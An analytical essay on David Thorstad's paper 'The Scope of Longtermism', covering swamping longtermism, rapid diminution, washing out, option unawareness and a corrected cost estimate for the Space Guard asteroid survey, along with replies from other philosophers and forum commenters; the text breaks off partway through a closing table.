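# David Thorstad's "The Scope of Longtermism": how many decisions does the far future decide?

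## What swamping longtermism claims, and for how many decisions

Longtermism is the view that in a large class of decisions the best option is one that is best for the long-term future. In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this class is much smaller than many longtermists suppose. He grants that it may include some decisions, such as whether to pay for a survey of dangerous asteroids. But in most decisions, he expects the far-future effects to be too small, or too evenly balanced between good and bad, to outweigh what happens sooner.

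The case for longtermism starts from how large the future could be. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and people may settle other planets in that time. If future lives matter as much as present ones, even a slight improvement in humanity's long-run prospects could matter more than any benefit confined to this century. Philosophers first developed the view with present-day philanthropists in mind. They advised donors to safeguard the long-term future, above all by lowering existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a comparably bad and irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. This leaves open whether the same reasoning applies to other decisions, such as how a health ministry sets its budget or what a family eats for breakfast. Thorstad calls this the scope question: of how many decisions is longtermism true?

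### The thesis

Longtermism comes in several forms, and how many decisions it covers depends on the form. Ex post value is the value an option actually produces. Ex ante value is the value of an option judged on the evidence available before acting. Thorstad takes it to be expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Many acts may change the course of history in ways nobody can foresee, so philosophers generally find longtermism easier to believe as a claim about ex post value. But people cannot base their choices on consequences they cannot foresee, and most of the scholarly debate, including Thorstad's paper, concerns ex ante value.

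Philosophers also separate axiological claims, about which options are better, from deontic claims, about what people ought to do. Someone might think, for example, that people ought to keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. Longtermists usually defend the axiological claim and then argue that, with so much at stake, the deontic claim follows on most views of duty. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in that order in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, first circulated in 2019. Thorstad considers only the axiological claim, so he does not need to settle how value and duty are connected.

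Thorstad also takes his starting point, axiological strong longtermism (ASL), from Greaves and MacAskill's early version. ASL is true of a decision when the option that is best ex ante belongs to a fairly small group of options whose ex ante effects on the very long-run future are best. It can therefore be true of some decisions and not others, so it makes sense to ask how wide its scope is. By 2021 Greaves and MacAskill had narrowed their thesis to the most important decisions facing humanity today. Thorstad keeps the older wording because the newer one would exclude a wide scope by definition. In a talk also called *The scope of longtermism*, he described the older wording as their penultimate statement.

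To make ASL exact, Thorstad divides the overall value V of an option into a short-term part S and a long-term part L, so that V = S + L. He measures all three as changes from a baseline, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. A longtermist option is then an option whose expected L is near the best on offer:

E[L] ≥ T × (the highest E[L] of any available option)

T is a threshold that stays the same across decisions, and Thorstad suggests setting it at 0.9. ASL holds whenever the best option overall is a longtermist option.

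A swamping option has to pass a different test. Its expected long-term benefit must be greater than the size of the expected short-term effect, good or bad, of every option:

E[L] > (the largest |E[S]| of any available option)

Here "any available option" includes options the agent has never thought of, so an option cannot stop being a swamping option merely because the agent learns of others. Swamping ASL is true of a decision when the best option is both a longtermist option and a swamping option. Thorstad wants to restrict the scope of this thesis.

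### Two small cases

Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Each case below is a choice between two options, X and Y.

| Case | Option | Expected S | Expected L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | Y | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | X | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | Y | 1 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

In case 1, Y is the best option. Its L of 40 is the highest available, so it is a longtermist option. It is also a swamping option, because 40 is greater than 10, the largest short-term effect in the case. Swamping ASL therefore holds. An agent who considered only the short term would have picked X and lost most of the value at stake.

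In case 2 the best option is X. The threshold for a longtermist option is 0.9 × 4.2, or 3.78, and X clears it with an L of 4. But 4 is less than 10, so X is not a swamping option. ASL holds here and swamping ASL does not. (With only two options, both of them near-best for the long term, the phrase "a fairly small group" does no work. Add a dozen options with an S below 10 and an L of zero, and the verdict is the same.)

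Now suppose someone shows that all the long-term figures are ten times too high. In case 1, X now totals 10.2 and Y only 4. X becomes the best option, but its L of 0.2 is far below Y's 4, so ASL fails along with swamping ASL. In case 2, the long-term figures fall to 0.4 and 0.42, but X is still the best option and still within a tenth of the best for the long term. ASL survives, and would survive a further cut by a factor of a thousand, because the same option does well in both the short term and the long term. Arguments that far-future effects are small don't change that, and Thorstad's main arguments are of this kind. They can defeat swamping ASL in a great many decisions and still leave ASL true in any of them where short-term and long-term value favor the same option.

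Thorstad accepts this limit. He calls the idea that options with the best short-term effects tend to be close to the best for the far future the "convergence thesis", and he does not try to refute it. Economic growth is the usual example, since it benefits people now and may also be among the best things for their descendants, although he notes that growth might itself be a swamping option.

Thorstad gives three reasons for targeting the swamping form anyway. First, the leading philosophical arguments for ASL, and most popular presentations of longtermism, rely on it. Second, it would change the most, because if swamping ASL is true, the options that looked best on short-term grounds are often not best. He concedes that this does not strictly follow, since a swamping option can also be near-best for the short term, but he observes that most of the examples longtermists offer are not. Third,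 the most persuasive arguments for moving from claims about value to claims about duty require long-term stakes so large that a duty to promote the good overrides competing duties. Those arguments are weaker where long-term value does not swamp short-term value.

The choice seems reasonable, because a longtermism that held only where it agreed with ordinary short-term judgment would give nobody a reason to act differently. But showing that swamping ASL has a narrow scope is a weaker result than showing that longtermism in general does, and the paper's title is broader than the claim it examines.

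A swamping option need not be the best option. Suppose a program has an S of −10 and an L of 11, while an alternative has an S of 10 and an L of 0. The program passes both of Thorstad's tests, since 11 is the highest L and exceeds 10, but its total is only 1, compared with 10 for the alternative. So finding a swamping longtermist option in a decision does not by itself make swamping ASL true of that decision. This problem disappears when the long-term benefit is many times larger than anything in the short term, as longtermists believe of the best work on existential risk.

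### How wide others take the scope to be

Among the longtermists Thorstad cites, Greaves and MacAskill make the most guarded claim. They defend longtermism for the most important decisions humanity faces today, though Thorstad reads them as sympathetic to a fairly wide scope. Nick Beckstead extended the view to global health in his 2013 doctoral thesis, where the long-run effects of keeping people well, such as faster economic development, might matter more than the relief of illness. Owen Cotton-Barratt went furthest, suggesting in 2021 that people should make even mundane choices, such as what to talk about at dinner, using proxy goals that track far-future value.

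These claims differ greatly, and not only in how many decisions they cover. Very few of the choices people make in a year are among the most important facing humanity. Greaves and MacAskill could be right about all of the most important ones, and the scope of longtermism would still be a tiny share of all decisions. Thorstad allows for this when he says that swamping ASL may be both true and important in some present-day decisions.

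Greaves has since taken up much the same question from the longtermist side, with Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin. Their paper, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), starts from what they call the standard argument. It holds that new technologies have raised existential risk to a worrying level, and that society could do a good deal to reduce it. The whole human future is at stake, and they give 10¹⁶ lives as a typical low estimate of its size, nearly all of them more than a century away. The argument concludes that reducing these risks has a far greater expected benefit than anything aimed at the next hundred years.

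Greaves and Tarsney do not dispute the argument, but they think that it establishes less than many longtermists believe. It directly supports only minimal longtermism, the claim that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to technological existential risks. Expansive longtermism goes further along three dimensions:

- Interventions. On the minimal view, reducing those risks may be the only way to improve the far future significantly in expectation. On the expansive view there are many ways, with little else in common.
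- Decisions. On the minimal view, the far future may be irrelevant to most choices. On the expansive view it is the main thing that determines which option is better in nearly all choices by nearly all people.
- Resources. On the minimal view, the case for shifting more money might run out once the world spent, say, 2% of its GDP on these risks. On the expansive view it would hold for decades to come, even with more than half of world GDP going to the far future.

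A person can take the expansive side on one dimension and the minimal side on another. Greaves and Tarsney think expansive longtermism may be true, but that the arguments for it are much less robust and more speculative than those for minimal longtermism. The difference also matters in practice because, if reducing technological risk is the only thing that works, the word "longtermism" may make many hopeless projects seem as strong as that one.

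Thorstad hardly disagrees with Greaves and Tarsney about how many decisions longtermism covers. None of them thinks the standard argument shows that the far future should determine what we eat for breakfast. They disagree about the decisions that minimal longtermism keeps. Greaves and Tarsney assume the standard argument's premises to see what follows from them, while Thorstad doubts that many leading proposals for reducing technological risk, including risk from AI, escape his objections. The decision he is readiest to concede concerns asteroids, a natural risk, and longtermists usually judge work on natural risks to be much less cost-effective than work on technological ones. A reader could therefore accept a narrow scope in Greaves and Tarsney's sense and still reject a good part of Thorstad's argument.

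The two papers also measure slightly different things. Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to publish a dangerous method. Publishing has an S of 5 and an L of −100, and keeping quiet, which is also the baseline, has zero for both. The long-term harm of publishing settles the decision. But swamping ASL is false of this decision, because the best option brings no long-term benefit over the baseline, and zero is not greater than publishing's short-term benefit of 5. The far future therefore determines the decision under Greaves and Tarsney's test but not under Thorstad's. His arguments may still apply to such cases, since reasons to expect small long-term benefits are often reasons to expect small long-term harms, but this doesn't follow from the definition of swamping ASL.

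### The paper, the blog and the book

Thorstad took a research post under Greaves at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2020, and the institute issued *The scope of longtermism* as a working paper in June 2021. Another version of the abstract, posted under the same title, bases the argument on a "rarity thesis", that the options that would make swamping ASL true of a decision are rare. The *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* has since accepted a revised paper. Thorstad's publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists it as forthcoming, with no date.

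Thorstad began retelling the argument on his blog, Reflective Altruism, in 2024. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) said that the series had three parts by that December, covering about the first half of the paper, and that he hoped to finish it in 2025. He also plans a book, *Beyond Longtermism*. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety, he said that he distrusts objections that claim to find a single fatal flaw in longtermism, because they need a very strong premise. The book will instead combine many overlapping challenges, each of which requires readers to accept fairly little, and will end with a case for shorter-term priorities. The scope paper is part of that project. Thorstad also edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett.

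Thorstad's moral starting points are close to those of the longtermists he criticises. He is sympathetic to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes, and to totalism, the view that an outcome is better if it contains more total wellbeing. He is also sympathetic to maximising expected value, and even to fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good can be worth more than a certain but modest good. Many critics of longtermism reject at least one of these. In *Blog update*, Thorstad says his research on longtermism mainly aims to show that someone who accepts such views can remain unconvinced by it. His objection is therefore mostly about probabilities and evidence, and a longtermist cannot answer it by defending the moral importance of future people.

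The objection has three parts, which Thorstad calls scope-limiting factors. Riley Harris's *Summary*, written for the Global Priorities Institute, lists them as rapid diminution, washing out and option unawareness. People are option-unaware when they haven't thought of some of the options physically open to them, even if they know a great deal about the options they have considered. This third factor is sometimes wrongly given as cluelessness, which means having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of its alternatives. Thorstad discusses cluelessness at the end of his paper, as a problem that a narrow scope would ease. If short-term effects swamp long-term ones in everyday choices, people can be clueless about the far future and still judge well which option is better.

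## Rapid diminution and washing out: why most acts may have little expected effect on the far future

An option can be swamping only if its expected long-term benefit is large. Thorstad gives two reasons why that benefit is usually small, both of which concern features of single options. Large effects on the far future may be extremely unlikely (rapid diminution), or the chances of large good effects and large bad ones may nearly cancel (washing out).

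### How quickly the probabilities fall

An option's larger possible long-term effects are usually less likely, and its expected value depends on how quickly probability falls as size increases. If the probability of saving more than x lives falls in proportion to 1/x, effects between a million and ten million lives add as much to the expected value as effects between a thousand and ten thousand, and the total keeps growing for as long as larger effects are possible. If the probability instead falls in proportion to 1/x², each tenfold range of sizes adds only a tenth as much as the one before, so the largest effects add very little. Thorstad calls this quick fall rapid diminution. It concerns the size of effects and not their date, though an effect usually has to last a long time to become very large.

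Thorstad illustrates rapid diminution with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centered on zero and with a standard deviation of ten lives. On this curve an effect of more than fifty lives has a probability below one in a million, and all the benefits beyond fifty lives together add about 0.000015 of a life to the expected value. (The good and bad halves of the curve also cancel exactly, so the example contains some washing out too.)

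If the same option had an additional one-in-ten-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives, its expected value would rise by a million lives. Greaves and Tarsney use 10¹⁶ as their low estimate of the number of future human lives. But the outcomes of thousands of such options would almost certainly show only the bell curve.

So the argument needs a premise about the world. Thorstad's is persistence skepticism, the view that most acts make no large and lasting difference to the long-term future. From this he infers that, for most options, the probability of a long-term effect falls rapidly as the size of the effect grows. The inference is not secure as it stands, because persistence skepticism only describes what usually happens. An option could make no large and lasting difference in all but one case in ten billion and still get nearly all its expected value from that one case. The argument therefore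 depends on evidence about how probable these rare, large effects are.

### What persistence studies have found

Thorstad looks for that evidence in persistence studies, where economists look for lasting traces of past events. Wartime bombing is a good test because it did immense damage and hit some places much harder than others. In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein (2008) asked whether the Allied bombing of Japan had pushed cities into a new stable pattern. They examined 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries and found no sign that it had, and bombed cities typically regained their populations. In an earlier study of Japan's regional populations from the Stone Age onward, they had also concluded that even large temporary shocks have no long-run effect on the size of cities.

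Thorstad reports a similar result from Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland's study of the American bombing of Vietnam. Half a century later, the most and least affected areas did not differ significantly on standard measures such as population, poverty and consumption. His most striking example is Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

Takeda and Yamagishi (2024) used newly digitized data to confirm Hiroshima's recovery, showing that the city's internal structure recovered within five years. They also built a model of where people choose to live and work, in which the center recovers because people and firms gain from being near one another. But the model has another equilibrium, in which the center does not recover. If the model is right, the bombing could have changed the city permanently, and the recovery is weak evidence that such an outcome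 was very improbable.

Economists have also found effects that seem to have lasted. The introduction of the plough may have changed fertility norms and sharpened the division of labor between men and women. The African slave trade may have lowered trust and prosperity in the regions it hit hardest, and the Catholic Church may have spread the psychological traits that researchers label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Thorstad gives three reasons not to make much of these findings. Many are controversial, and he cites Morgan Kelly's 2019 paper *The Standard Errors of Persistence* among the works that dispute them. Such findings are also rare in a field whose results he calls largely negative, citing Hans-Joachim Voth among others. Finally, in most of the examples the short-term effects mattered about as much as the long-term ones, as with the slave trade, which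 killed and enslaved millions of people.

This last reason is weaker than it looks, because economists can trace an old event only if it left evidence in the records, and events that do so tend to have large immediate effects. The short-term effect Thorstad gives for the plough is higher farm productivity, which itself lasted for many centuries.

Thorstad's conclusion has also become stronger. In the 2021 working paper, he counted "a few-dozen effects" that might be more persistent, and concluded only that the literature may not give strong support to the hope that long-term effects will swamp short-term ones. In the revised paper, he mentions "a few effects" and concludes that long-term effects far larger than the short-term ones are usually highly unlikely. The older wording fits the evidence better. A few dozen possible cases among the events that economists have studied can show that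 lasting effects are uncommon, but not whether their probability is one in a million or one in ten billion.

These methods also miss effects that are common to all the places being compared. Comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts measures only how the districts differ. If the bombing changed the outcome of a war, or every country's attitude to nuclear weapons, it affected both groups, and the comparison would not detect it. Thorstad concedes in a footnote that the atomic bombing had significant long-term effects, since it ended a major war. His claim covers only the demographic and economic effects that one might have expected to persist. Longtermists, however, are mostly interested in effects on the world as a whole.

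Replying to Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell questioned the Hiroshima example because a city that regains its pre-war population may still be smaller than it would have been without the bomb. If the bombing set its growth back ten years, it may stay ten years behind, and most of the loss may still lie in the future. This objection works against the population figures for Hiroshima and Nagasaki taken alone. It is weaker against comparisons between cities, because a bombed city that stayed ten years behind would remain smaller than similar cities that weren't bombed until growth levelled off and the gap closed.

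### How long an effect would have to last

History may be a poor guide to what acts can do from now on. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, argues that events other than existential catastrophes could have permanent effects through lock-in, in which civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. It describes two ways this might happen. Artificial general intelligence could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups and check themselves against the originals. And if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first division of space among rival groups could be permanent. Lesser events might then matter by leading to lock-in. A dictator who holds power for ten years could use that time to secure twenty more, and still be in power when technology that makes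 the regime permanent arrives.

*Beyond Existential Risk* treats lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. Persistence studies can hardly refute this, since none of the events they cover took place under conditions that made lock-in possible. But the argument applies most directly to a few choices, such as how to set up a first world government, while Thorstad's claim is about most choices. An ordinary act could still have a minute chance of changing the outcome of one of those few, so the dispute again depends on how much minute chances are worth.

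In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compared spending $1 million on public health, where it buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk. His figures for reducing existential risk are deliberately pessimistic. He supposed that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of that effort, which raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

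After the thousand years, "nullifying events" occur at an average rate of r per year. Some are later catastrophes that destroy the civilization that the money helped to save. Others, such as the evolution of another intelligent species, would have replaced a civilization that had died out. Once either kind of event happens, the earlier spending no longer makes any difference. If humanity stays on Earth and enjoys six billion years of healthy life annually, then

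expected benefit ≈ (2 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (6 × 10⁹) / r years of healthy life

This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one nullifying event in 80 million years. If people settle other stars, the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time, and the threshold rises to 0.000135, or about one event in 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks the true rate could plausibly lie below the higher threshold, but he calls the lower one extremely demanding. Both thresholds also depend heavily on his pessimistic assumptions. If $1 million improved the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the future solar system held a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, spending on existential risk would be the better choice even without interstellar settlement, provided r stayed below about 0.006.

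Nobody knows r, the rate of nullifying events, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. Suppose someone thinks interstellar settlement has a one in a thousand chance of happening and that, if it does, there is a one in a thousand chance that r is no more than one event per million years. With Tarsney's other figures, the spending on existential risk has at least 47 times the expected benefit of the health spending. Nearly all of that benefit comes from a scenario with a probability of one in a million, in which the money has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of changing the outcome. Tarsney concludes that the epistemic challenge is serious but does not defeat longtermism for anyone who maximizes expected value, and that the case for longtermism may depend on a willingness to act on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

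Tarsney's model tests whether effects last. It assumes that the money makes survival more likely and that survival is good. Washing out is a reason to doubt that people can usually tell whether the effects of their acts will be good or bad.

### Good and bad effects that cancel

Thorstad does not rely on rapid diminution alone, because he accepts that some acts have a real chance of long-term effects far larger than their short-term ones. He notes that a driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, but might equally crash into the founder's chief opponent. When the probabilities of long-term effects are nearly symmetric about zero, the possible gains and losses mostly cancel in expectation.

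He expects near-symmetry to be common. On a popular Bayesian view, someone who knows nothing about an option's long-term value should start from a symmetric prior, meaning initial probabilities that favor neither good nor bad outcomes. Evidence can then tilt these probabilities, but evidence about the far future is usually thin. For example, the Roman sack of Carthage greatly changed the course of Western civilization, but it is still very hard to say whether the change was for better or worse.

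For a formal version Thorstad turns to a model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. A forecast is the true value of an act plus random error, and both the prior and the error follow normal curves. An agent who sees a forecast s should then expect a value of D × s, where

D = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance)

If the noise variance is 99 times the prior variance, D is 0.01, and the agent should expect 10 lives when the forecast is 1,000. D approaches zero as forecasting gets harder.

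This kind of shrinkage can make modest forecasts negligible, but astronomical ones are harder to remove. The same factor of 0.01 turns 10¹⁶ lives into 10¹⁴, and reducing the figure to 10 lives would require a noise variance about 10¹⁵ times the prior variance. The formula also assumes a normal prior, which makes very large effects practically impossible. Suppose instead that the prior gives one chance in ten billion to an effect of 10¹⁶ lives, split evenly between saving and losing them. This prior is symmetric, so its expected value is zero. Weak evidence that is twice as likely if the effect is good as if it is bad would shift about two thirds of that probability to the good outcome and leave one third on the bad, raising the expected value to more than 300,000 lives. Two thirds of the possible benefit cancels out, as Thorstad would predict, but the remainder still exceeds almost anything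 the act could do in the short term. The washing-out argument therefore depends on rapid diminution to limit the stakes, at least wherever the evidence slightly favors one direction.

### The forecasting record

Thorstad argues that the noise in long-range forecasts is large. Only a few studies have tested predictions 20 to 30 years ahead, and he describes the results as mixed, with reasonable accuracy on only some subjects. Tarsney is somewhat more pessimistic. He cites a 2013 study of technology forecasts by Shannon Fye and colleagues, who found statistical evidence that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses, and Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, whose accuracy declined toward chance five years out. But he adds that Tetlock's experts stayed significantly above chance, and that many of the forecasts in such studies are too imprecise to support firm conclusions.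 Thorstad knows of no studies that test predictions centuries ahead outside narrow scientific fields.

Thorstad gives two more reasons for pessimism. First, very few economists and risk analysts will make forecasts for centuries ahead, and those who advise on very long-term risks increasingly use methods that don't require probabilities. He acknowledges that this may partly reflect professional caution. Second, the value of the future depends on many quantities. An aid agency may predict fairly well how many malaria deaths a bed net program will prevent, but the nets also affect population, economic growth and government health spending.

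The track record may even overstate forecasters' skill, since most such studies test predictions of what will happen. A longtermist needs to know what difference an act will make, which also requires predicting what would happen without it.

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues from this kind of ignorance that nobody can justifiably believe any available act will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. He thinks nobody can justifiably expect even nuclear war or human extinction to have worse consequences than the alternative on that timescale. Thorstad's more moderate version allows exceptions such as the asteroid survey.

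### Why washing out is not cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. An agent is in simple cluelessness when there is no more reason to expect good distant effects from one act than from another. Leaving the house a minute early could change who meets whom, and eventually who is born, but so could leaving a minute late. These possibilities cancel out, so the agent can ignore them. In complex cluelessness, the agent has real evidence on both sides and no good way to weigh it. For instance, distributing bed nets might speed up a country's growth but might also weaken its public health services.

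Philosophers often model complex cluelessness with imprecise probabilities, as Andreas Mogensen does in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). The agent then has a range of probabilities instead of a single number, so the possible long-term benefits and harms don't cancel out. Suppose an act saves 10 lives now, and in the long run will either save 1,000 more or cause 1,000 deaths. If the probability of the good outcome is exactly 0.5, the expected long-term effect is zero and the act is worth 10 lives. If the probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected long-term effect ranges from −200 to +200 lives and the total from −190 to +210, so the agent cannot say whether the act is better than doing nothing. Thorstad notes that complete symmetry may be the wrong assumption in such cases.

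He nevertheless thinks that a narrow scope for longtermism would ease the problem in everyday decisions, where Greaves had also suggested that people should not exaggerate how clueless they are. But a narrow scope is not enough by itself. In the example with 1,000 lives at stake, the agent cannot establish that the act is a swamping option, but is still clueless. Washing out does not help either, because it relies on precise, near-symmetric probabilities that the agent lacks. Rapid diminution can help if it shrinks the long-term stakes enough. If it cuts them from 1,000 lives to 20, the same range of probabilities puts the expected long-term effect between −4 and +4 lives, so an act that saves 10 lives now is clearly worth doing. But the short-term difference between the options must also be large enough. If the agent must choose between saving 10 lives and saving 9, an uncertainty of four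 lives in how their long-term effects compare leaves the choice open.

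## Option unawareness and the asteroid case: when one good option is enough

Rapid diminution and washing out apply to single options, but swamping ASL is a claim about decisions, which may offer many options. One swamping option among thousands can make swamping ASL true of a decision, provided it is also the best. Thorstad must therefore show that decisions where swamping ASL is true are rare, not just that swamping options are. To do this, he relies on option unawareness, which reduces the number of options that count.

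### From rare options to rare decisions

Suppose each option has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a swamping option, independently of the others. A choice among twelve options then has about a 1.2% chance of including at least one, while a choice among 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. If every physically possible act counts as an option, most decisions involve millions of options.

Thorstad thinks that most of these should not count. He imagines someone fleeing masked attackers down an alley, who wonders whether to turn left, turn right or fight. A better option would be to break a weak ventilation pipe that is in plain sight, which would spray the attackers with steam. The person knows enough physics to work this out but hasn't thought of it. Many decision theorists would deny that this person acts wrongly by leaving the pipe alone. Ex ante judgments already allow for what people don't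 know about their options, and on this view they should also allow for options people haven't considered.

Thorstad mainly applies this idea to childhood blindness, one of the causes to which Nick Beckstead extended longtermism. For most children, he expects the value of preventing blindness to come mainly from the short term. But there may be seventeen children whose treatment, each on a particular day, would greatly improve the world's future. A donor with $5,000 could in principle pay for those treatments, but actually chooses among half a dozen well-known charities, and probably none of these is a swamping option.

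This example is in some tension with the argument from washing out. The special treatment plan has a high ex ante value only if the available evidence, fully analyzed, would identify those seventeen children, which Thorstad supposes it might. But if evidence about the far future is as limited as he argues elsewhere, it probably would not. The donor would then have no swamping option even with every possible act included, so option unawareness matters most where washing out is incomplete.

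Counting options is also difficult. A donor can give $5,000, or $4,999.99, or the same sum a minute later, but such variations don't make a swamping option more likely. Thorstad asks readers to count only options that differ in relevant ways, and admits that he has no formal test for this. The options people consider also aren't a random sample. A donor who wants to improve the far future will look for options that do so and needs to find only one, so the counting argument works best for people who aren't looking for them.

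*The Case for Strong Longtermism* suggests that those who know of no good option could fund research to find one. Thorstad replies that the value of such research depends on how likely it is to succeed and how good the resulting options would be. A few hours of reading may cure shallow unawareness, but he is concerned with deeper kinds. In his talk, Thorstad added that reducing extinction risk might justify trillions of dollars of investment, so even an expensive search could be worth funding. Ridding the world of parasitic worms would cost only billions, so examining millions of regions to find the perfect place to treat them probably isn't worthwhile. The case for funding research is therefore much stronger for a donor who can support any cause than for one who has settled on a single cause.

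Thorstad's definition of a swamping option has a further problem, because it compares the option with every other, including those the agent has never thought of. Suppose Congress could have spent $70 million to produce a drug that nobody had thought of and that would have saved 100 million lives. An asteroid program that saved two million future lives in expectation would then fail the test, even if it was by far the best program anyone knew of. If the unrestricted choice set can include the seventeen children, it can also include the drug. It would be more consistent to apply every part of the definition to the options the agent is aware of, and accept that learning of a new option can change which options are swamping.

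Unawareness of options is different from unawareness of outcomes. Someone might know that Congress can fund an asteroid survey but never consider that the survey could encourage research into deflecting asteroids, a technology that might be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. Shrinking the choice set does not make people aware of the outcomes they have missed. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* discusses this problem as "conscious unawareness", meaning that people know there are possibilities they have missed. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science. They treat such gaps much like ordinary missing information, which does not make a decision irrational at the time. That seems right, but the agent still has to put some value on possibilities nobody has thought of, and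 it is hard to see what evidence could support one value over another.

### What the Space Guard Survey was worth

Thorstad is most willing to concede the decision Congress faced in the early 1990s about whether to fund the Space Guard Survey or spend the money on something else. The survey is a group of projects that track asteroids and comets near the Earth. It has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide, for $70 million.

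To value it, Thorstad counts only impacts in the next century. Asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries. He supposes that an undetected one would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, and takes 10¹³ as the lowest estimate of the expected number of future lives. If a warning would always prevent the extinction, then

expected lives saved = 10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,667

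cost per life = $70,000,000 / 1,667 ≈ $42,000

Thorstad's own figure is about $7 per life. He gives it in his talk, in the 2021 working paper and in the manuscript accepted by the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, where a footnote lists the probability of an impact among the factors multiplied. But the $7 figure leaves that probability out. Multiplying 10¹³ lives by one in a million gives 10 million lives, at $7 each.

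After the correction, the survey no longer beats saving lives now on Thorstad's lowest estimate of the future. He uses GiveWell's figures to put the cost of saving a life now at several thousand dollars. At $5,000 per life, $70 million would save 14,000 people, more than eight times as many as the survey. The survey breaks even with saving lives now at about 8.4 × 10¹³ future lives. At 10¹⁶, it saves a life for $42, and it would still match the $5,000 benchmark if a warning had only a 1 in 120 chance of preventing the extinction.

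Thorstad's figures suggest that the survey does not come out ahead on every estimate, but a small credence in a much larger future is enough to put it ahead. Someone who is 99% confident that the future holds 10¹³ lives and gives the remaining 1% to 10¹⁶ should expect the survey to save a life for about $3,800. Thorstad accepts the longtermist's valuation only for the sake of argument, so his position does not depend on the $7 figure.

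The scope-limiting factors do little to weaken this case. If people avoid extinction this century, their descendants can survive for a very long time, so the effect can persist unless other catastrophes are likely to follow. Washing out is limited because the evidence is unusually good. Astronomers have a long record of accurate predictions, geologists can study past impacts, and NASA scientists were willing to estimate the probability of another. Forecasters also have few quantities to predict, because most of the long-term value depends on whether humanity survives and whether its survival would be good. Unawareness was not an obstacle either, since Congress knew of a workable program at a reasonable price.

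This defense is more persuasive about the direction of the effect than about its size. The impact rate comes from NASA, but the one-in-a-million chance of extinction is Thorstad's assumption. He also cites estimates of future lives ranging from 10¹³ to 10⁵⁵, and a good record of predictions in astronomy cannot narrow that range.

### Where to give a dollar

In the discussion that Mathers started in May 2025, Philip Trammell argued that this concession gives away far more than one old budget decision. Whoever is deciding where to give a dollar can give it to the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation, two nonprofits that work on monitoring asteroids and comets. Trammell takes the argument from *The Case for Strong Longtermism* and gives it two premises:

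- Giving to GiveWell's top charity is the way to do the most good in the short term.
- Giving to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good, nearly all of it in the long term.

It follows that longtermism is true of every decision about where to give money. The factor of two matters because the best option might not be asteroid monitoring. If the top GiveWell charity does 1 unit of short-term good, the best option must be worth more than 2 units in total, since asteroid monitoring already is. No more than 1 of those units can be short-term, so more than half of the best option's value must lie in the far future.

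Swamping ASL requires a little more, because the best option must also be near-best for the long term. If the threshold for near-best is 0.9, as Thorstad suggests, a tenfold margin would guarantee this, as long as the option with the highest long-term value does no short-term harm. Thorstad used the same margin in his talk to define a "strong swamping option".

Trammell adds that none of Thorstad's three factors weakens the argument. Even if most acts have no lasting effect and most long-range forecasts are worthless, donors know of one exception, and they need only one.

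A commenter, titotal, replied that Thorstad regards asteroid monitoring as a special case and that his objections apply much more strongly to other causes, such as AI risk. Trammell called this a non sequitur, and he is right on the question of scope. Scope depends on how many decisions include a swamping option that is also the best, and a single unusual option can appear in many decisions. Thorstad's own reason for introducing option unawareness depends on this point.

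Karthik Tadepalli objected that longtermists defend their position with asteroid monitoring but mainly fund other interventions, which rest on quite different premises. Trammell answered that he was defending neither AI risk reduction nor longtermism, only the claim that Thorstad's paper does not refute the earlier argument. Tadepalli's objection does not show that the scope is narrow, but it does show that a wide scope might be of little practical use to longtermists, because a donor persuaded only by the asteroid argument has no reason yet to fund anything else.

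Another commenter, David T, challenged the second premise by arguing that governments may already pay for enough monitoring, in which case an extra dollar achieves little. This seems the most serious of the replies. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021) estimates that spending $1.2 billion to find every remaining asteroid more than 10 kilometers wide would reduce the risk of extinction within a century by one in 300 billion, according to Harris's summary of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. The table compares the cost of saving one future life on that estimate with the corrected figures for the Space Guard Survey.

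| Expected future lives | Space Guard Survey | Finding the remaining large asteroids |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | $42,000 | $36 million |
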